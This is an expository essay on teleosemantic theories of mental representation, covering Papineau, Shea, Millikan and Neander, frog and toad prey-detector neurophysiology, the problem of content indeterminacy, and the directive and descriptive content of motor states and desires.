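Papineau states his version of the theory in terms of what makes behaviour succeed. Suppose that a consumer whose function is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with a behaviour B. Then R represents the condition C that ensures that B achieves E. For the cell firing at 50 spikes per second, B is a turn of 20 degrees to the right, E is facing the target, and C is the presence of a target 20 degrees to the right.

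The content depends on which end we choose as E. If E were survival, the content would have to be that there is a *harmless* target 20 degrees to the right, because poisonous prey would not help the animal survive. Papineau instead uses what he calls a component's specific function, the most immediate effect it is supposed to have within the larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, and it has done this even if the lungs fail to put oxygen into the blood. Likewise, the motor system has done its job when the animal faces its prey, even if the prey is poisonous.

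One part of the visual system can also be the consumer of another. According to Papineau, an edge detector's output represents edges because the next stage uses it in a way that suits edges when constructing a representation of a whole object. That stage in turn represents objects because of how further consumers use its output. Presumably the chain has to end in behaviour, or the account would face the regress it was meant to avoid.

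Papineau originally developed the theory for beliefs. He first explains the content of desires by their functions, and then identifies the content of a belief with the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires that also motivate them. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief behind this action is true if there is food in the fridge. But people never act on one belief alone, and this person also has a belief about where the fridge is. Papineau therefore applies the formula to sets of beliefs, and finds the content of one belief by comparing the sets that include it. The belief about food might combine with the belief that the fridge is in the kitchen or, in another house, that it is in the garage. In both cases, the person gets food only if there is food in the fridge.

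A harder problem is that even a full set of true beliefs does not guarantee success. The action also depends on gravity and oxygen, and the person may have no beliefs about either. The sensory version has the same problem with the word "ensures", since a target 20 degrees to the right may jump away during the turn. Simon Blackburn and Bence Nanay have suggested different ways to amend the account of belief, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is unclear how best to do so. Millikan's version has an advantage here because it requires only that the correspondence help explain past successes, and we can cite one condition in explaining a success without listing all the others it depended on.

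### Shea's exploitable relations

Shea accepts that content depends on what explains successful behaviour, but he adds that the internal state must be related to the condition it represents in a way that the system can exploit. One such relation is correlation, meaning that the occurrence of the state changes the probability of the condition. Another is structural correspondence, the map-like relation on which structural theories rely. One of Shea's case studies is the "cognitive map" in the rat hippocampus. If cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to activate each other, a rat could use these connections to work out a route. The correspondence gives the cells content only if the rat uses it.

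The requirement makes a difference if the alarm neuron fires at random. Suppose that predators are present 5 per cent of the time. In 100 firings there will be a predator about 5 times, and the average gain will again be 405 units. Fleeing still succeeds only when there is a predator, so on Papineau's formula the firing arguably still means "predator". On Shea's theory it does not, because the firing makes a predator no more likely. Shea's theory seems to give the better answer, since the animal would have gained just as much by fleeing at any other 100 moments. Papineau could reply that a random process cannot have the function of firing when there is a predator, but then he too would need some relation between the state and what it represents. Millikan has come closer to requiring such a relation in recent work, arguing that representations carry natural information about their contents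 when they are produced Normally.

A neuron can meet Shea's requirement even if it is often wrong. If predators are present on only one occasion in 2,000, and the neuron is right one time in 20 when it fires, a predator is a hundred times more likely than usual when it fires. The firing can therefore carry exploitable information even though 95 per cent of the alarms are false.

### Is the theory too liberal?

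Many philosophers object that the theory implies there are representations almost everywhere. Under the basic conditions stated in Artiga's *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, a state is a representation if it lies between a sender and a receiver, the sender has the function of producing it when some condition holds, and the receiver has the function of acting in a certain way in response. Meerkats' alarm calls meet these conditions, but the states of some very simple organisms seem to meet them too. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down, away from oxygen-rich water, which is toxic to them. A bar magnet can lead them up to the surface instead. On the theory, the alignment of their magnets then appears to misrepresent the direction of safe water.

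Burge denies that these bacteria represent anything. He says their states only register information, meaning that they respond to stimulation and have the biological function of doing so. We could assign accuracy conditions to such states, but in his view this "gains no empirical traction", because the bacterium's sensitivity and its function already explain what it does. Burge thinks that perception requires perceptual constancies, which are capacities to track a property of an object while the stimulation varies. De Sá Pereira's example is a tiger that stalks a deer and perceives the deer's size correctly at different distances, although the deer's image on the tiger's retina grows as the tiger approaches.

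William Ramsey raises a related objection in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. His "job description challenge" is to explain what a state does within a system that makes it a representation and not merely one of the causes of behaviour. Neuroscientists often call a state a representation because it responds reliably to some condition and causes an appropriate reaction. Ramsey calls such states "receptors" and thinks they fail the challenge. He compares them to the firing pin of a gun, which reliably responds to the trigger and sets off the cartridge but does not represent the trigger. In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of the book, Tonneau (2011) writes that Ramsey accepts only the structured representations of the computational theory of mind as true representations.

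Critics object that a state with the function of correlating with something still does not have truth conditions. Mann and Pain reply that critics often mistake teleosemantics for the claim that content is correlation plus function. They agree that some versions, including Dretske's, make this claim, but deny that Millikan's does. Her mapping rule is the correspondence that a signal is *supposed* to have, given how its sender and receiver evolved to work together. Smoke correlates with fire, but no process designed smoke to guide anyone's behaviour, so smoke without fire is not a false signal. Whether a signal is true or false explains why its receiver succeeds or fails. Mann and Pain think that critics such as Burge have not said clearly what else truth conditions require.

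The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin add a further requirement, that a state with content must represent its object under a particular description or in a particular way. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory doesn't need such ways of representing. Hutto and Myin otherwise accept much of the biological account, including the function of these states in guiding behaviour, and deny only that the states are true or false. Mann and Pain suggest that without the extra requirement, the disagreement might be merely verbal.

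John Haugeland argued that biological functions cannot explain how a whole species could be mistaken. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds also avoid butterflies with an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, though these are generally edible. Haugeland argued that because every normal bird responds in this way, nothing in their biology implies that they mistake the stripes for yellow. This may be a good objection to a theory that bases content only on what normally triggers a state. On a consumer-based theory, however, the state represents poisonous butterflies, because avoiding butterflies helped the birds' ancestors when the butterflies were poisonous. Every bird is therefore wrong about the striped ones.

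None of these replies excludes the bacteria. Ramsey's challenge is easier to answer for the cell that guides turning, because its rate determines how far the animal turns. The relation between rate and direction also explains why some turns succeed and others miss by a certain angle. But much simpler devices also depend on a graded correspondence with their surroundings, such as the car headlights Mann and Pain describe, which become brighter as the light outside fades.

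Shea's theory is somewhat stricter, because it applies only to systems that produce an outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs. If a plant closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, the closing is not robust, but if it also closes them when the light changes, the closing is minimally robust. The firing pin presumably fails this test. The bacterium may fail it too, depending on whether different orientations of the magnetic field count as different inputs.

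Burge's requirement is stricter still, but some sensory neurons might satisfy it. Suppose the animal in the turning example can move its eyes. If the cell's rate depended only on where the image fell on the retina, a target straight ahead would produce different rates as the eyes moved, and many turns would miss. If the visual system corrects for eye position, a target in the same direction produces the same rate wherever its image falls on the retina, which is a simple constancy. De Sá Pereira accepts Burge's criticism about bacteria but argues that biological functions can still explain representation where there are constancies, because a predator could rarely catch its prey without tracking it accurately. Teleosemantics would then apply to fewer states than Millikan intends, but it could still explain the content of the perceptual states that Burge recognises.

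## What the prey-detecting neurons of frogs and toads represent

Frogs and toads eat small animals that move, and some of their neurons fire when such an animal comes into view. Teleosemantic theories all tie the content of this firing to its function, but they differ on whether the content is "food", "fly", "small, dark, moving thing" or something else. More physiological research alone is unlikely to settle which is right, since researchers already know in some detail what makes these neurons fire and what the frog or toad does next.

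### Convexity detectors in the frog's eye

A frog will starve among motionless insects, but it leaps at almost any small thing that moves, including a dangled piece of meat. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) investigated how much of this selectivity comes from the eye. They recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve and from the ends of these fibres in the optic tectum, the main visual area of the frog's midbrain. Each frog faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, and the experimenters moved small objects over its inner surface with a magnet from outside.

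They found four main kinds of fibre. One responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fourth kind, the "net convexity detectors", responds to small dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. These fibres fire when an object up to about 3 degrees across enters their receptive field, the region of the view in which a stimulus can affect them. They fire most when the object is about half as wide as the field. If the field is 7 degrees wide, a dark square 8 degrees across produces no response when it enters edge first, but a good one when it enters corner first. The overall light level has little effect on the response.

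Lettvin and colleagues also moved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, through the receptive field, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

These results tempted Lettvin and his colleagues to call the fibres "bug perceivers". Their stated rule is more cautious, since it says that a fibre measures only the quality that excites it most. Under this rule, the fibres measure a combination of shape, contrast and movement, which a pellet on a magnet can also have. The word "bug" adds a claim about what the fibres are for.

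### Worms and antiworms

In toads, the philosophical discussion concerns cells in the tectum itself. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, compared the firing of several kinds of cell with the toads' behaviour towards black stripes on a white background. A stripe moving along its long axis resembles a crawling worm. They called the same stripe an "antiworm" when it moved at right angles to that axis. They started with a square of 2.5 millimetres and made one side 2, 4, 8 or 10 times as long.

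In the behavioural experiments, they counted how often each of 20 toads turned towards a stripe. The toads preferred worms, and they turned less and less often as the antiworms got longer. To measure the preference, Ewert and colleagues used a "discriminative value", where W is the average response to a worm and A is the average response to an antiworm of the same size:

D = (W − A) / (W + A)

If toads turned 30 times a minute towards the worm and 10 times towards the antiworm, D would be 0.5. If they turned only towards the worm, D would be 1.

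The firing rates came from separate experiments on immobilised toads. For each class of cell, Ewert and colleagues correlated the curve relating firing rate to stripe length with the corresponding curve for behaviour.

| Class of cell | Location | Cells recorded | Correlation for worms | Correlation for antiworms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
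| R4 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | Pretectal region | 21 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5.1 | Tectum | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5.2 | Tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

T5.2 cells match the behaviour best, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because each curve is based on only five lengths and R2 cells in the retina match the behaviour almost as well. A correlation also compares only the shapes of two curves, so Ewert and colleagues cite the discriminative values as further evidence. They found no cell that responded exclusively to worms.

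Recordings from freely moving toads connect the cells more directly to behaviour. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* reports that a worm-like stripe made a T5.2 cell's firing rate climb steeply, and the toad turned towards the stripe shortly after the peak. An antiworm produced one or two spikes, and the toad stayed still. Electrical stimulation of the layer that contains these cells makes a toad hunt even when there is nothing to see. T5.2 cells in the area that triggers snapping send axons towards the neurons that control the jaw and tongue. In Millikan's terms, the retina and the circuits behind it are the producer, and the prey-catching system is the consumer.

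T5.2 cells are selective partly because of inhibition from the pretectum, a neighbouring region whose TH3 cells respond to large objects and antiworms. Ewert recorded from the same T5.2 cell before and after destroying part of the pretectum on that side. After the lesion, the cell fired in strong bursts and no longer distinguished worms from antiworms. The toad turned towards any moving object and no longer tried to escape from threatening ones.

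Other lesions support this account. *Influence of pretectal lesions on tectal responses to visual stimulation in anurans* (1996) reports that cutting the connection between the pretectum and the tectum nearly abolished discrimination, though the toads could recover. Toxins that kill cells but spare the fibres passing between them confirmed that the pretectum was responsible. The forebrain seems to control the pretectum in turn. *Forebrain-mediated control of visually guided prey-catching in toads* (1991) reports that removing the forebrain stops toads from catching prey, and that an additional lesion to the pretectum makes them hunt indiscriminately. These experiments show that the cells' selectivity and the toad's depend on the same circuit, but not that T5.2 cells alone select the prey, since a pretectal lesion removes inhibition from much of the tectum.

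### Three sources of indeterminacy

When a toad catches a worm, light from the worm reaches the toad's eye, a T5.2 cell fires, the toad snaps, and the meal helps it survive. Selection favoured the cell because of this whole sequence, so it is hard to say which part of it the firing represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three problems.

One difficulty is that a chain of causes leads from the prey to the neuron, and the neuron could represent any link in it. Dretske raised this problem in 1986 with bacteria whose internal magnets guide them to water without oxygen. The magnets indicate this water only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, so a bar magnet can lead the bacteria the wrong way. If the magnets' function is to indicate water without oxygen, they then misrepresent where it is. If their function is to indicate the field, they make no error,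 even when the bacteria die. Adding a second detector, such as one for light, would not solve the problem, because the state could then indicate "magnetic north or reduced light".

Dretske proposed that a creature's states have determinate content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of nearer causes could serve as the content. But this requirement implies that an inborn sensory system could not misrepresent anything, and he later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement. The toad's preference for worm-like objects is inborn. Ewert reports that toads have it when they leave the water, before they have caught any prey. Hand-feeding can change what toads respond to, but it makes them less selective and does not obviously give them a new way to detect food.

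Fodor's problem is about properties that occur together. He imagined an environment in which all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have been equally good for the frog, so its history would fit either description of the detector's function. If the content depends on which description we prefer, biology has not determined it. The same object has both properties at the same time, so this problem, unlike Dretske's, does not involve a chain.

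Neander identified a further problem. Selection usually favours a trait for several effects at once. In her example, antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin took up more oxygen. This let them move to higher ground with richer pasture, so they were healthier and left more offspring. All of these effects contributed to the selection of the haemoglobin. Similarly, a frog's detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them and so feed itself. This problem would remain even if pellets were as common as flies, because both the response and the food helped preserve the detector.

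### Food

On Millikan's theory, the frog's state means that there is frog food at a certain place. The function of the prey-catching system is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so because there was food where the frog snapped. Neither light nor a small, dark, moving thing that is not food can feed a frog.

Critics object that this procedure makes the content too specific. An infected fly can kill a frog, and so can a crow standing nearby. Neander concluded that on Millikan's theory the state would mean something like "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan replies that the state could mean this only if the visual system had the function of producing states that match these conditions. To have that function, the system would have to respond to something that carries information about infections and crows, and nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries such information.

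This reply may also rule out information about food, because nothing that reaches the eye distinguishes food from a suitable pellet either. Suppose that 60 per cent of the small, dark, moving things a frog sees are food, and that 95 per cent of this food is uninfected. The probability that such a thing is uninfected food is then 57 per cent. If 60 per cent is enough for information about food, 57 per cent seems enough for information about uninfected food. Papineau's notion of a specific function seems more promising, because the prey-catching system has done its own job once the frog has swallowed food, infected or not.

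Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu (1992) is meant to show that Millikan's theory can give the wrong content altogether. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red, such as the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red, since the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there.

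Millikan accepts that B means there are fewer snorf in that direction. She argues that a state can represent something other than its cause. Otherwise, a tortoise could not represent food, because nutritional value is invisible. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red, but this is doubtful, since people climb hills for the view.

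The flag test shows only that red triggers the behaviour, which Millikan can accept. On her theory, the kimu who run to the flag are mistaken. Her verdict is hard to believe mainly because Pietroski has given the kimu a desire to see red, which already seems to have red as its content. A toad can catch prey without a desire to see worm-like shapes, so the story is a weaker objection to the view that T5.2 firing represents food.

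### Small, dark and moving

Neander's own theory starts from what causes a sensory state. On her definition, a state R of a sensory system S represents C, and not some nearer cause, if it meets two conditions:

1. Selection favoured S for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured S for producing R in response to nearer causes, it did so because responding to them was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

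The first condition rules out food as the content. A frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. Selection favoured the response because small, dark, moving things were often nutritious, but on Neander's view their nutritional value is not part of the content. A frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet therefore makes no mistake. The theory also avoids assigning contents about infections and crows, and it implies that the kimu represent red.

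The second condition excludes the light that travels from the fly to the eye, because responding to the light was useful as a means of responding to the fly, and not the reverse.

This theory still allows for error. The state misrepresents if something large and looming causes it, or if brain damage makes an animal snap at the experimenter's hand. Ewert's lesioned toads are probably real examples of this error, since their T5.2 cells fired strongly in response to antiworms.

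Ewert also found evidence that the tectum tracks properties of objects and not just of their images. In freely moving toads, tectal neurons responded to an object's actual size, while retinal cells responded to the angle it covered. In immobilised toads, both responded to the angle. An object 5 millimetres wide and 70 millimetres away covers the same angle as one 10 millimetres wide and 140 millimetres away, so a cell that responds differently to the two must be using more than image size. This does not fully answer Dretske, because some combination of the image and information about distance still comes before every response.

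Price and Marc Artiga question whether Neander's second condition is consistent with the basic idea of her theory. Schulte thinks it is, but argues that it gives the wrong contents in some imaginary cases and arguably in real cases of smell. For example, if selection favoured responding to molecules in the air as a means of responding to the fruit that released them, the second condition makes the state represent the fruit, although one might think it represents only an odour. Schulte's version keeps the causal approach but revises the second condition, which concerns distance, to avoid these results.

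Todd Ganson objects to the causal requirement itself. Animals can judge distance from cues that correlate with it but are not caused by it. Suppose, for example, that in an animal's habitat nearby ground is usually green and distant ground brown. Distance does not make the ground brown, but the animal could still use colour to decide how far to jump. If a patch of nearby ground is brown, the animal jumps too far, apparently because it has misrepresented the distance. Neander's theory seems to rule out this misrepresentation, because distance does not cause the animal's state even when the animal judges distance correctly.

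E. J. Green argues that, given Neander's account of which properties are causally relevant, a visual state that seems to represent an object moving between neighbouring places really represents something in one place and then something in the next. If he is right, her theory doesn't quite give the content "small, dark, moving thing" either.

### Flies, both contents or neither

Manolo Martínez argues that the content is the natural kind that explains why the useful properties so often occur together. For the frog, that kind is something like a fly. Artiga combines this proposal with Millikan's theory and extends it to representations of things that are not natural kinds. The proposal suits Fodor's frog, but real toads also hunt beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes. A kind broad enough to include all of these would probably also include many animals that toads can't eat.

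Nicholas Agar includes every property that contributed to selection, so the state means "small, dark, moving frog food".

In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier (2018) argues that the firing of the toad's T5.2 neurons has two contents. On this "probabilistic-informational" theory, a state represents whatever it has the function of covarying with, whether or not that thing causes it. T5.2 firing has the function of covarying with both a worm-like shape and prey, so it represents both. Neander counts this as a defect, but Collier thinks it is an advantage because the two contents explain different things. However, the firing also covaries with uninfected prey, and Collier needs some reason why this is not a third content.

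Karl Bergman thinks we should accept some indeterminacy in what the frog represents. He considers it "well-behaved", more like the vagueness of an ordinary word than a complete lack of meaning, and sees good reasons to think it does not extend to human beliefs and desires. This indeterminacy would also explain why philosophers have never agreed about the frog.

The table shows what each view implies if the relevant cell fires in response to each of five things. The row for Bergman is based on the assumption that a case is indeterminate whenever "small, dark, moving thing", "food" and "fly" lead to different answers.

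| Content | Edible fly | Edible beetle | Poisonous fly | Moving pellet | Hand, after brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food (Millikan) | Correct | Correct | Error | Error | Error |
| Small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Fly (Martínez, Artiga) | Correct | Error | Correct | Error | Error |
| Small, dark, moving food (Agar) | Correct | Correct | Error | Error | Error |
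| Both shape and prey (Collier) | Both correct | Both correct | Shape correct, prey wrong | Shape correct, prey wrong | Both wrong |
| Indeterminate (Bergman) | Correct | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Error |

### What the content has to explain

Neander recommends choosing the content that scientists need for their explanations, but scientists do not all use the same words. Wang and Arbib (1991), who model the toad's visual system, write that T5.2 firing signals a "worm-like stimulus". Ewert prefers "prey detector" to "worm detector" because the cell's output measures how well a stimulus fits the category of prey, as determined by the toad's behaviour. This category includes whatever toads hunt, even strips of cardboard, so his usage does not support the view that the cells represent food.

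Collier describes a case that favours Neander's view if the aim is to explain how the cell discriminates. The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* tastes bad to toads and is not their prey, but it activates T5.2 cells and toads try to catch it. The cells fire because of the worm's shape and movement, and saying that they represent prey does not explain this. Neander adds that, according to mainstream theories of vision, the brain represents surface features before deeper properties such as being food. A theory on which the toad's visual system represents only food would leave out that first stage.

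Collier follows Dretske and Price in holding that content should also explain behaviour. Snapping is appropriate when there is prey, and a worm-like shape makes it appropriate only because things of that shape are usually prey. For a toad to represent prey, its snapping must also depend on a state that covaries with prey. If there were always prey around and toads flicked out their tongues at random, they would often catch something, but we would not say that they represented prey.

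One of Ewert's experiments illustrates the difference between the two explanations. A toad snaps at the front end of a black stripe moving across a white background. When the stripe is white and the background black, the toad snaps at the back end and usually misses. According to Ewert, the toad aims at where the light dims. A black stripe darkens the background at its front end, and a white stripe uncovers dark background at its back end. Dimming explains where the toad aims, but to explain why it misses, we also have to mention where the prey would be, because the toad has located the dimming accurately.

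Neander can explain the miss without including prey in the content, by saying that the toad correctly represents a visible feature that is a poor guide to prey in these conditions. Millikan can explain the discrimination by saying that shape and movement cause the cell to fire but are not what it represents. Both theories are therefore compatible with all of the experiments, and the question is which explanation needs to appeal to content.

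Excitation from other cells in the tectum and inhibition from the pretectum explain why a T5.2 cell fires for worms and not antiworms, and this explanation does not seem to need any claim about what the firing represents. Neander's point about stages of vision would be a good reply if a later stage in the toad's brain worked out from the shape that the object was food. But T5.2 axons run towards motor neurons, and the firing may lead to a snap without any such stage. This favours "food" or "prey" as the content of T5.2 firing, since that content explains why some snaps succeed and others fail. The case for "small, dark, moving thing" is stronger for cells in the frog's retina, because the brain still has to process their output before the animal acts.

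## How motor states and desires get content that the world must match

A toad's T5.2 cells fire when something shaped like a worm moves past, and the firing can lead almost directly to a snap. The firing might therefore be an instruction to snap, as well as or instead of a report that there is prey. An instruction is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we assess motor instructions by whether they are executed correctly, and desires by whether they are satisfied.

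Content that the world must match is called directive, and content about how things are is called descriptive. Many philosophers use "imperative" and "indicative" instead. Shea avoids these words because they also name grammatical moods, and a sentence's mood can differ from its content. For example, someone may use the indicative sentence "the door is open" to get another person to shut it.

### Direction of fit

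In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word on his list, but the shopper can't, because his mistake is in what he bought. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because the detective's list has to match the purchases, while the purchases have to match the shopper's list.

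The same kind of mismatch can arise in a motor system. Suppose an internal state specifies "arm at 30 degrees" when the arm is at 20. If the state describes the arm, it is wrong by 10 degrees and should change to 20. If it directs the arm, the arm should rise by 10 degrees.

"Ought" is a metaphor here, because nothing in the motor system has intentions like those of the shopper and the detective, which determine which list is at fault. Some philosophers appeal instead to what the states tend to do. Michael Smith (1987) held that a desire tends to persist when a person perceives that its condition does not hold, and disposes the person to bring that condition about. But a state can fail to do what states of its kind usually do. Two equal lines may go on looking unequal after someone has measured them, but the perceptual state is still a description. Similarly, an instruction to move a paralysed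 arm is still an instruction, even if it has no effect.

### Functions in place of the metaphor

Teleosemantic theories explain a state's direction of fit by how its consumers, the systems that respond to it, succeeded in the past. Suppose two systems respond to a neural state that specifies an arm angle of 30 degrees. One tenses the leg muscles to keep the animal balanced, which worked when the arm was at 30 degrees, so the state is descriptive for that system. The other contracts the shoulder muscles, which was useful because it brought the arm to 30 degrees, so the state is directive for that system. The state still has the function of raising the arm even if the arm is now paralysed.

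Millikan defines directive and descriptive representations by what they do for the mechanisms that use them. Artiga quotes her definitions in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. A representation is directive if it has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they produce its satisfaction condition. The truth condition of a descriptive representation is the condition to which it adapts its users, so that they can perform their own functions. Patrick Butlin also draws the distinction in terms of consumers, the systems that use a representation. Ward (2026) quotes him in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* as holding that directive content concerns what the consuming systems are to do. Ward herself would count a directive state as a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. Papineau takes the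 content of a desire to be an effect that the desire has the function of producing. He builds his account of beliefs on this, so any mistake here would affect that account too.

Shea does not require separate producers and consumers, so he states the distinction for any internal component R of a system S that carries exploitable information about a condition C:

- R has the directive content "produce C" if R's producing C is part of the explanation of how S performs its task functions.
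- R has the descriptive content "C holds" if C's holding when R occurs is part of this explanation, and the explanation does not depend on R's producing C.

In both cases the explanation has to be "unmediated", meaning roughly that it appeals to the relation between R and C itself, and not to some other condition that C accompanies. The second definition needs its last clause because an effective instruction makes its own result more likely. For example, a state that leads an animal to get sugar correlates with the animal's getting sugar. Without the clause, this state would also describe the animal as getting sugar, and every other instruction that usually works would likewise describe its own result.

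A directive state can also have descriptive content if another part of the system relies on it. When a person is about to hold out an arm, the motor command for the arm also triggers muscles in the legs and pelvis to tense, before any feedback from the arm could arrive. Tensing these muscles keeps the person upright only if the arm goes up, so Shea argues that the command also has the descriptive content that the arm will shortly be raised. The command causes the arm to rise, but this doesn't matter to the explanation of balance, because the adjustment would work just as well if it depended on some other sign that the arm was going up.

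Motor systems can also predict the results of a command in a separate step. Suppose the target is 30 degrees and the current command would raise the arm to only 27. A copy of the command goes to a mechanism called a forward model, which estimates that the arm will reach 27. The system then uses the 3-degree difference to correct the command before any feedback arrives. On Shea's account, the command in this system is purely directive, because a separate state, the forward model's output, describes the expected position.

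An instruction can specify an end or a means. Shea allows that one state may have the content "get sugar" while another has the content "move the right hand to this place". The first helps explain why the animal gets sugar rather than something else, and the second helps explain how it gets the sugar.

### States that describe and direct at once

Millikan thinks the simplest representations all have both kinds of content. She calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks to it. The call means "there is food here" because coming to the hen helped earlier chicks when there was food there. It also means "come here and eat" because its function is to get chicks to do so.

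In the earlier example of the cell that guides an animal's turns, a rate of 50 spikes per second also has two contents. It means both "there is a target 20 degrees to the right" and "turn 20 degrees to the right". These contents concern different conditions, so the description can be true while the instruction is unsatisfied, as when the target is 20 degrees to the right but the animal's leg gives way.

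Whether the activity of motion-sensitive neurons in area MT directs behavior as well as describing motion depends on what that activity causes. Shea considers a simplified system in which MT activity directly controls a reaching movement in the direction of motion. There, the activity would both describe the motion and direct the reach. But what people do when they see something move depends heavily on context, so he thinks human MT activity is only descriptive.

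Artiga argues that Millikan's theory doesn't allow for this kind of exception. On her theory, some condition always explains the consumer's past successes, so every representation has descriptive content. Every representation also has the function of getting its consumer to do something, so it has directive content too. This is a problem for Millikan and Papineau, who want to allow for purely descriptive beliefs and purely directive desires. They think these pure kinds developed from primitive pushmi-pullyu states, but if Artiga is right, the pure kinds could never have developed.

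The natural reply is that a belief is not tied to any particular behaviour. Papineau holds that a state loses its imperative content once it no longer serves specific behavioural routines. Artiga tests this reply by imagining beavers that respond to a tail splash in many ways. Some hide, some run, some guard the burrow, and others stop to consider what to do. Millikan can still say that the splash means danger, because all these responses were useful only when there was danger. But to say so, she has to specify which responses count. The splash then has the function of producing one of these responses, so its directive content is "hide, or run, or guard the burrow, or stop and consider".

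Shea replies that such a long disjunction is unlikely to explain why any of the responses worked or why the beavers kept it. The reply is convincing for states such as beliefs. Millikan's example is a belief that there is an umbrella in the closet, which can help someone keep dry or work out whether a friend has returned the umbrella. If the belief had directive content, that content would have to be an instruction to do any of the things the belief might help with, and almost anything the person did would fulfil it.

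Artiga also claims that every directive state must have descriptive content, since a consumer always depends on some circumstances to produce its effect. Shea's toy machine is a useful test. It rolls to the charger at 10 metres by matching its position register r, which Shea treats as descriptive, to its target value t, which he treats as directive. The wheels need a level track whatever the value of t, so the level track is not part of what t represents. They can reach the 10-metre mark whether or not the charger is there. If their function is only to bring the machine to the place that t specifies, t is purely directive, but if their function is to recharge the machine, t arguably also represents that there is a charger at 10 metres. A defender of pure directives therefore has to choose the narrower function, which matches what Papineau calls a component's specific function.

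The machine has separate registers for its position and its target, but one vehicle can play both roles at different times. Shea illustrates this with place cells, neurons in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is at a particular location. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that once the rat has planned a route, the cell for the next location becomes active as a target, and the rat moves to reduce the difference between this activity and the activity for its present location. The same cell would then sometimes have the content "I am at this place" and sometimes "go to this place". Philosophers often describe beliefs and desires similarly, as two attitudes a person can take towards one content. Shea prefers to include the direction of fit in the content, because in most simple systems no vehicle changes roles.

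### What a desire is for

The standard teleological account identifies a desire's content with a particular kind of effect that the desire has the function of producing. In *Naturalizing the content of desire*, Schulte (2019) argues that most naturalists have assumed without justification that some version of this account will work. He rejects it, arguing that it has at least three difficulties, and proposes his own teleological account instead.

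A desire has a chain of useful effects. Hunger makes an animal walk to food and eat it. The food nourishes the animal, which then lives longer and has more offspring. Selection favoured hunger because of all these effects, just as it favoured the frog's prey detector because of a whole sequence of events. The table shows how the choice of effect matters in three invented cases.

| Content of hunger | The animal walks to food, but a rival takes it | The animal eats a pellet with no nutrients | An experimenter feeds nutrients through a tube |
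|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to food | Satisfied | Satisfied | Unsatisfied |
| Eating | Unsatisfied | Satisfied | Unsatisfied |
| Nourishment | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied | Satisfied |
| Having more offspring | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied | Depends on later events |

It is hard to accept that the content of hunger is reproduction, because fear and thirst also contributed to reproduction, so all three states would have the same content. Carolyn Price's account rules out movement as the content. According to Shea, she holds that a state has directive content only if selection favoured it for producing an outcome through different behaviours in different circumstances. Hunger makes an animal walk, climb or dig, depending on where the food is, so it is not a desire for any of these movements. Shea objects that this condition would deny content to the motor programs that control each movement. His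 objection is a reason not to apply the condition to every directive state, but the condition could still be correct for desires.

Price's condition doesn't exclude nourishment, since all the behaviours that led to eating led to nourishment too. If it were combined with Papineau's preference for immediate effects, the content would be the first effect that the various successful behaviours share, which is eating. This fits how people usually talk about hunger. But the theory would then need a reason to stop at the first shared effect, and the history of selection does not provide one.

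Another way to choose a link in the chain is to see when the animal stops, since there is no point in pursuing a goal that has been reached. Shea discusses Imogen Dickie's proposal that a state has directive content only if the behaviour it prompts ceases when the system detects that the goal has been reached. Millikan requires something similar, but only of purely directive states. Shea thinks Dickie's requirement is too strict, because the system would need a separate description of the goal and some way of comparing it with the directive state. A bee's dance, for instance, can direct other bees to nectar even though the dancer never checks whether they arrive.

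Even when an animal checks whether it has got what it wanted, we may not be able to tell from this what it wanted. Suppose an animal stops drinking once its throat has been wet for a minute, long before the water has reached its blood. It might have wanted a wet throat, or it might have wanted water and used its throat as a sign that it had drunk enough. To decide, we would first have to know whether the signal from the throat represents wetness or water, which is the same problem as with the frog.

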